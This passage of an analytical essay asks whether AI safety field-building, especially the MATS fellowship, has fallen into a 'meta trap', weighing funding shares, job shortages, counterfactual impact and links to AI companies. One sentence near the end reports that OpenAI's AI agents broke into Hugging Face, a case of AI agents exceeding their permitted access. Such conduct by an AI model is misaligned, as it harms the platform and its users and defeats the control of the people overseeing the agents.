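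The connections are easy to find. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a stream in which fellows work under staff of the programme's funder. Kidd runs MATS, sits on the boards of a shared office in London and an incubator for safety organisations, makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, and advises several other groups in the field. Transformer discloses that it also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and people in these positions often know things an outsider would miss. But if they are wrong about which research is useful, their colleagues will probably be wrong in the same way.

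Selection can reinforce this. In MATS's analysis, references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than other kinds of reference, though they added little to predictions of mentors' ratings once other information was taken into account. The scoring system for the experimental track in summer 2026 also multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.6 if her experience was distant from the streams she had applied to, so an excellent biologist could lose 40% of her research score because nobody at MATS worked on anything similar. Preferring people who can start quickly is sensible, but Transformer complains that the field already hears too little from people like her.

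A fellowship's research can concentrate on one idea. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of the presentations were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability misguided and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work in that branch, and Apollo split off its interpretability work in 2025. Interpretability may still prove valuable, but when half of a cohort works on one approach, half of its research is at risk if the field loses confidence in that approach.

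Kidd agrees that echo chambers are a danger. He says MATS picks some mentors for variety, puts people who disagree with one another on its selection committee, and requires people to declare conflicts of interest, including those involving romantic partners or frequent collaborators. Choosing mentors at least forces MATS to take a position on which research is worth doing, a question Hurford accused some donors of avoiding. Critics can see the list of mentors and object to it, and some have.

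Some of the work has also passed review outside the AI safety community. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, wrote a paper on steering a language model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. It won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024 at ACL, the main conference on natural language processing. The award is notable because researchers in that field had complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored its conferences and rediscovered its methods. Of the spring 2024 extension fellows, 75% published their results in some form, and conferences accepted 57% of that work. Reviewers from other fields can tell whether a method works and whether it is new, but they have no special ability to judge whether it will make AI safer. Outside review therefore answers only part of Transformer's objection.

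### Who would have done the work anyway?

A programme that selects the strongest applicants also selects those most likely to succeed without it. When MATS asked fellows in summer 2023 what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 50% said independent research, 46% said studying on their own, and 41% said working at a technology company. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

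In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is separate from the 78% figure for careers. "Possibly" is a much weaker answer than "probably", since someone who thinks there was a one-in-five chance that she wouldn't have written the paper could honestly answer "possibly". Another 14% said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six months.

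The cost of an additional researcher depends mostly on how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, which is uncertain. At $40,800 per fellow, and with 75% of alumni in safety work, MATS spends about $54,000 for each alumnus in the field. If a third of them would otherwise have stayed out, each additional researcher costs about $163,000. If only a tenth would have, the cost is $544,000. Even $544,000 might be acceptable if the researcher stays in the field for ten years, but not if they stay for two. Kidd's figure of $40,800 per fellow is also out of date, since the stipend and computing budget alone now come to $43,200 for the 12 weeks.

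MATS could narrow the range quite easily. For summer 2026, it made offers to about 120 people and put about 63 more on a waiting list. It could compare those on the list who never got a place with a similar number whom it only just admitted. If the fellowship raised the share who go into safety work from 50% to 75%, detecting the increase would take about 55 people in each group, so one or two cohorts might be enough. Some people on the waiting list would join another fellowship instead, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds to a field that already has other programmes.

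It is also unclear how the programme helps. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about what they had gained, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills and contacts can make someone a better researcher, but a stronger CV may only help an alum get a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. The field gains nothing from that unless employers had been overlooking the alum. The survey was voluntary, and alumni with successful careers were probably more likely to answer.

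Fellowships also use the time of mentors, who could otherwise do research. If mentors spend three hours a week on each fellow, a cohort of 100 takes 3,600 hours, or about two years of an experienced researcher's work. Shah complained that estimates leave out time like this, and Kidd's $40,800 figure appears to leave it out too. But mentors get more in return than researchers who advise a pipeline project. Fellows work on their mentors' agendas for three months, and mentors hire some of them. MATS handles the advertising, housing and much of the selection. Nanda said this had let him mentor many more people than he could have alone, and that several had gone on to very influential jobs.

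Some mentors' hours are more useful than others', though. Alumni in the 2024 survey reported that the most helpful mentors had more experience and more time, and that the least helpful lacked one or the other. So MATS can't save much of its mentors' time without making the fellowship worse. Researchers still seem to want the job, since MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor for winter 2026. Mentoring is evidently worthwhile for them and their organisations, but a mentor who gains a good employee may have hired someone who would otherwise have worked for another safety organisation.

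## Has AI safety field-building shown the symptoms?

MATS could be an excellent fellowship even if the field as a whole trains too many fellows. Whether AI safety is in the meta trap depends on things no single programme controls, such as how much of the field's funding goes to growth and whether there is work for the people it trains. There is decent evidence on some of these and very little on others.

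### How much goes to growth

The only proposed benchmarks for the share spent on meta work come from effective altruism. Todd thought a movement should spend 10–20%, and leaders at a 2020 meeting favoured 23%. A share far above these would be a sign of the trap, especially if it kept rising and nobody could explain why.

Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders from the summer of 2026, estimates Coefficient's public AI safety grants that year at about $400 million, which would make field-building's share 38%. Its estimates for all funders total roughly $550 million. Field-building's share of that total would be 27% if the other funders gave it nothing, but they gave some, since MATS also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for donations.

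Both percentages are above Todd's range, but most possible corrections would lower them. The $400 million leaves out grants that Coefficient didn't publish, while Bergal's total may include some of them. Her team also works on other catastrophic risks, and fellowships spend much of their money on stipends and computing, which support research as well as recruitment. The largest omission is the safety work that AI companies and governments fund themselves. If that came to $300 million in 2025, which is only a guess, field-building's share would be about 18%.

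Bergal also says that her team's 11 people are a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking staff, but they would be 16% of the 70 AI safety staff reported in the bulletin. The bulletin's figure may include people who don't make grants. Coefficient has also been hiring quickly, and its technical safety team tripled in about a year.

Field-builders seem to be a smaller part of the workforce than of the budget. A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The count has no category for field-building. It lists MATS, Constellation and a shared office in London under technical research, with 48 staff between them, and omits BlueDot, Kairos and 80,000 Hours. If the missing field-builders number another 100, field-builders make up about 12% of the workforce. Commenters objected that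 the count also misses many academics and others who work on safety outside safety organisations, so the share may be lower.

In Todd's 2019 figures for effective altruism, meta work had 6% of the money and more than a third of the most engaged people. In AI safety, field-building seems to have a larger share of the money than of the people, probably because field-builders pass on much of their money to trainees, while companies and governments employ many of the researchers.

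The shares for 2026 could be very different. By the bulletin's estimates, giving will more than triple to about $1.8 billion, with the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, going from nothing to $250 million and Longview going from $60 million to about $350 million. The Longview estimate is double the rise in the total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. If field-building still got $150 million, its share would drop to 8%. It would need about $480 million to stay at 27%. Coefficient's share of the giving would fall from 72% to 56%, so the field would depend a little less on one funder's opinion of field-building.

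More money for AI safety may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. One per cent of that $40 billion would match Coefficient's public AI safety grants for 2025.

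Such money can also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, are also heavily invested in AI. One person Chen consulted reported that Claude put the chance of a crash at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. If field-builders expanded their intake because of these donations, a crash would leave many people halfway through their training with nobody able to hire them.

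### Recruits who become recruiters

In Club Club, most new members take up recruiting. If recruiters supply all of a field's growth, and field-builders leave at the same rate as everyone else, the share of field-builders in the field drifts towards their share among new recruits. For example, if 60% of recruits become field-builders, field-builders eventually make up 60% of the field.

AI safety is nowhere near 60%. Kairos and Constellation expected programmes to train about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026. Even if all 300 became field-builders, they would be only 13% of the trainees, and many of them are preparing for policy or journalism. Most of the student organisers in Kairos's programme have also gone into research, whereas Hurford's trap would keep too many people in field-building.

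These figures describe what people train for, and some will change jobs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, found that around 80% still worked in AI safety, but did not separate field-builders from researchers. Its author made the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and without formally defining safety work. The dataset includes only 218 people from MATS, which had trained 446 by 2025, and people who had left the field were probably more likely to be missed.

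The same dataset shows that 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship. The rate was 7% at MATS and 20% at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. The author thought this was inefficient. A commenter replied that some people need six months of support to change careers instead of three. That seems fair, though people can also take a second fellowship because they have no job offer.

Some field-building programmes produce more field-building programmes. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), two came out of the Generator Residency for generalists. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive is for technical people moving into policy. Donors to the residency therefore paid for residents who started programmes, and the people those programmes train may then do safety work. That is a long chain, but both programmes aim at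 skills that employers say they lack, and in a year or two anyone can check whether the participants got jobs that use those skills.

A stranger product of the same system is *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 study of programmes' rejection letters. It came out of Gen Stream, another programme for generalists, and resembles the work of Hurford's Club Club because someone training in field-building was studying how field-builders reject applicants. The study is still useful, because hundreds or even thousands of people can receive such a letter each time a fellowship runs.

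### More fellows than jobs

A movement that recruited for its own sake would keep bringing people in whether or not it had work for them. At first sight, AI safety appears to be doing this. The 2025 count and an earlier one by the same person suggest that the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. Another year at that rate would add about 440 jobs, but 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish fellowships in 2026.

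The gap is smaller than it looks, since some people do two fellowships, part-time programmes take students who don't need a job yet, and the count leaves out much of academia. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with 80% of alumni staying in the field. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found safety work, the field would gain 1,600 people and more than double in a year. Unless it grows much faster than it has so far, a smaller share of 2026 fellows will find safety work than in earlier years.

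Employers attribute the shortage of places to a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations had this problem even when they had money to hire. These organisations therefore chose people who needed little supervision, and trusted a recommendation from a colleague they knew far more than a list of publications. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

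Fellowships avoid the shortage of supervisors for a few months. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes a programme with about 100 mentors for every 120 fellows. A researcher who can spare a few hours a week for one summer may be unable to supervise an employee for years, so fellows can get excellent training for jobs that their mentors can't offer.

In early 2023, a researcher at a safety organisation was already complaining that junior people had plenty of ways to train but very few organisations to employ them. The field has nearly tripled since 2022, so it has evidently absorbed many of them. But field-builders have known about the bottleneck for more than three years, and research fellowships still produce mostly junior people.

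Low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of a trap, because any popular career has similar rates. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but people usually apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. Most people's chances are lower than that, because the same strong applicants get several offers.

Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs. This counts strongly against the idea that they recruit for the sake of numbers, since an organisation that judged itself by headcount would fill its places.

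Attracting more applicants also takes time, mostly the applicants' own. Suppose a programme with 100 places doubles its applications from 1,000 to 2,000, the new applicants are as good as the old, and selectors' ratings correlate with true promise at 0.5. The average promise of its fellows then rises by about 0.15 standard deviations. If each extra applicant spends five hours applying, together they spend 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. The improvement may be worth that time if a few outstanding people do most of the good. But like the researchers' time that Shah worried about, the applicants' hours won't appear in the programme's budget.

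The evidence suggests that AI safety is more like an ordinary crowded profession than a recruiting scheme. But crowding still weakens the multiplier argument, which assumes that a recruit adds a career's worth of work. When the number of junior posts is fixed, a recruit who gets one displaces someone else and adds only the difference between their contributions. A senior recruit who can supervise three juniors adds her own work and makes room for theirs.

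### The people left over

BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and about one in seven now works full-time in the field. Some of the rest are still students, and others wanted to understand AI for a job they already had. Nobody seems to have surveyed them to find out how many hoped for a safety career and couldn't get one.

The best available account comes from the former field-builder who argued that people should try research before helping others into it. Two or three years ago, this critic met BlueDot graduates who had believed that taking one course after another would eventually make them researchers. They finished, could not get into the next programme and did not know what to do. A couple were put off AI safety altogether. In 2026, the critic spoke to people who had recently taken introductory courses and got the impression that little had changed. This evidence comes from a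 few conversations, and the critic was looking for such problems, but it is consistent with what employers told MATS.

The study of rejection letters draws on letters from more than 20 organisations, collected largely through the author's colleagues who had been turned down. Almost every letter told the applicant to try again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, applies for a fellowship and is rejected may therefore be referred back to BlueDot in the rejection letter. No one designed this loop, and the advice is sensible for applicants who have never taken a course.

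Some programmes handle rejection better. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* praises ML4Good, which runs introductory courses and has seven versions of its rejection letter. ML4Good invites overqualified applicants to teach and directs others to a more suitable subject. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, offers its best unsuccessful applicants an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. The same piece proposes a shared template for organisations that send only a few sentences. Telling people what share of applicants like them eventually get in would help even more, because for some the right decision is to stop applying.

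### Did the movement help build the AI companies?

Hurford feared that the movement would grow without achieving anything, but some critics of field-building think it has had large and harmful effects. One reader of Bergal's essay argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. The reader wrote that field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if these companies are counted, but wasn't sure that they should be.

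The charge is that without the movement these companies would have started later or not at all, and that the world would then be safer. Bergal mainly disputes the second claim. She thinks that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophes, and that the world would be worse off with neither. In her view, the companies didn't speed up AI enough to deprive society of much useful time, and if AI had developed more slowly, society would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. She also thinks a few more recruits will hardly accelerate AI in the future, because so much money and talent now goes into it for other reasons.

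Her strongest point is about the future. A few hundred people make little difference to an industry of this size, but by the same reasoning a few people could have made a large difference when it was tiny, so the argument doesn't justify what was done in the early years. She is also right to demand consistent credit, but that only settles what to include in the calculation. The result still depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of these companies and what people would have done with the extra time, and nobody has good evidence on either.

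Habryka also wants the benefits counted as broadly as the costs. He finds it plausible, but not obvious, that the overall record is negative. One benefit he values is the movement's long public history of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which has made it one of the few groups people turn to when they want to know what to do. That could outweigh the harm from faster development.

His main complaint is that some field-building undermines what other field-building has achieved. He would confidently predict that some kinds will be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad, though individual organisations may be exceptions. When another participant asked which were which, he said that, roughly, the bad kind largely sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, while the good kind puts them where their main incentive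 is to help others understand the situation accurately.

By this test, Anthropic's fellowship looks doubtful. More than 35% of its past fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety. Anthropic presents this as a success, and it is one if safety staff make the company more careful. Habryka would worry that the company changes them instead. The percentage doesn't show which is happening, and MATS's figures on how many alumni work on safety and how many on capabilities have the same problem. In the dataset of alumni from nine fellowships, about 30 people (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

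Another commenter thought that even this way of counting was too generous. Safety techniques that work on current models may let companies release stronger ones sooner, without helping to control systems far more capable than people. In that case, some of the alumni in safety jobs should be counted as doing harm. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme form of this argument but knew people who did.

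Field-building can also do harm on a smaller scale. 80,000 Hours warns that field-building may discourage the most capable people, who tend to have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks such failures are much rarer than successes, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

Money from the AI companies' success is now likely to fund much of the field's growth. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on what the AI companies are worth. Her example is Redwood, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other group after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Redwood may well have investigated impartially, but people in a field whose donors own shares in AI companies will find it harder to conclude that the field should never have helped to create those companies.

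### Closures and changes of course

People who cared only about growth would not close a programme that worked badly or publish embarrassing figures. 80,000 Hours has done something close to the first with its headhunting service and something close to the second with its advertising.

MATS has also examined its own decisions. Until 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS introduced a central review for the summer 2026 cohort and then tested how well it had worked. It published the results, including unflattering findings about its coding test, while it was redesigning the process for the next cohort.

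Closures are harder to find. CAIS's *Field Building Projects* lists the Center for AI Safety's active and past projects separately, so some have ended. But competitions and workshops can end on schedule, so their ending doesn't show whether they worked. The clearest case of a programme stopped for poor results is still 80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which the organisation restarted two years later.

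Research organisations don't close often either. The 2025 count lists only three of its 70 technical organisations as closed, and one of those, MIRI, is also in the list of advocacy groups. The count probably misses organisations that shut down early and left little trace online. Even so, it suggests that field-builders' survival is not unusual. Funding has been growing, and weak organisations of every kind last longer when money is easy to get.

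The record on openness is mixed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports newcomers and new projects with small grants, hasn't published a report on its payments for a long time, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. The fund is reorganising and warns of delays. BlueDot began making grants in 2026 and plans to increase them from $400,000 to about $4 million. An organisation that recruits people, trains them and then funds their projects can help them past the point where others get stuck. But it also has a reason to think well of the people it trained, so someone else should judge whether their projects succeed.

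Coefficient Giving has changed its approach in a more promising way with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Starting with the work leaves fewer steps that can fail than general recruitment, which brings in able people in the hope that they will find something useful to do. The project may also create some of the jobs that trained researchers can't find, but it is too recent to have results.

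### Verdict on each symptom

The evidence for the verdicts below varies greatly in quality, so the last column gives the finding that would most change each verdict.

| Symptom | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth takes too much of the money | Present in philanthropy by Todd's standard; unmeasured for the whole field | A breakdown of spending that includes companies and governments |
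| Recruits mostly become recruiters | Absent among people in training | Job records five years on that separate field-builders from researchers |
| Programmes train more people than the field can employ | Present for junior researchers | A large rise in supervised junior posts |
| Fellowships fill places for the sake of numbers | Absent | Fellowships lowering their standards in order to grow |
| Graduates are stranded | Unmeasured; a few personal accounts | A survey of people who finished a course and didn't enter the field |
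| Growth has done net harm through AI companies | Unmeasured | Good evidence on how much the movement sped up AI |
| Failing programmes carry on | Unmeasured; some have corrected themselves | A record of closures with the reasons for them |
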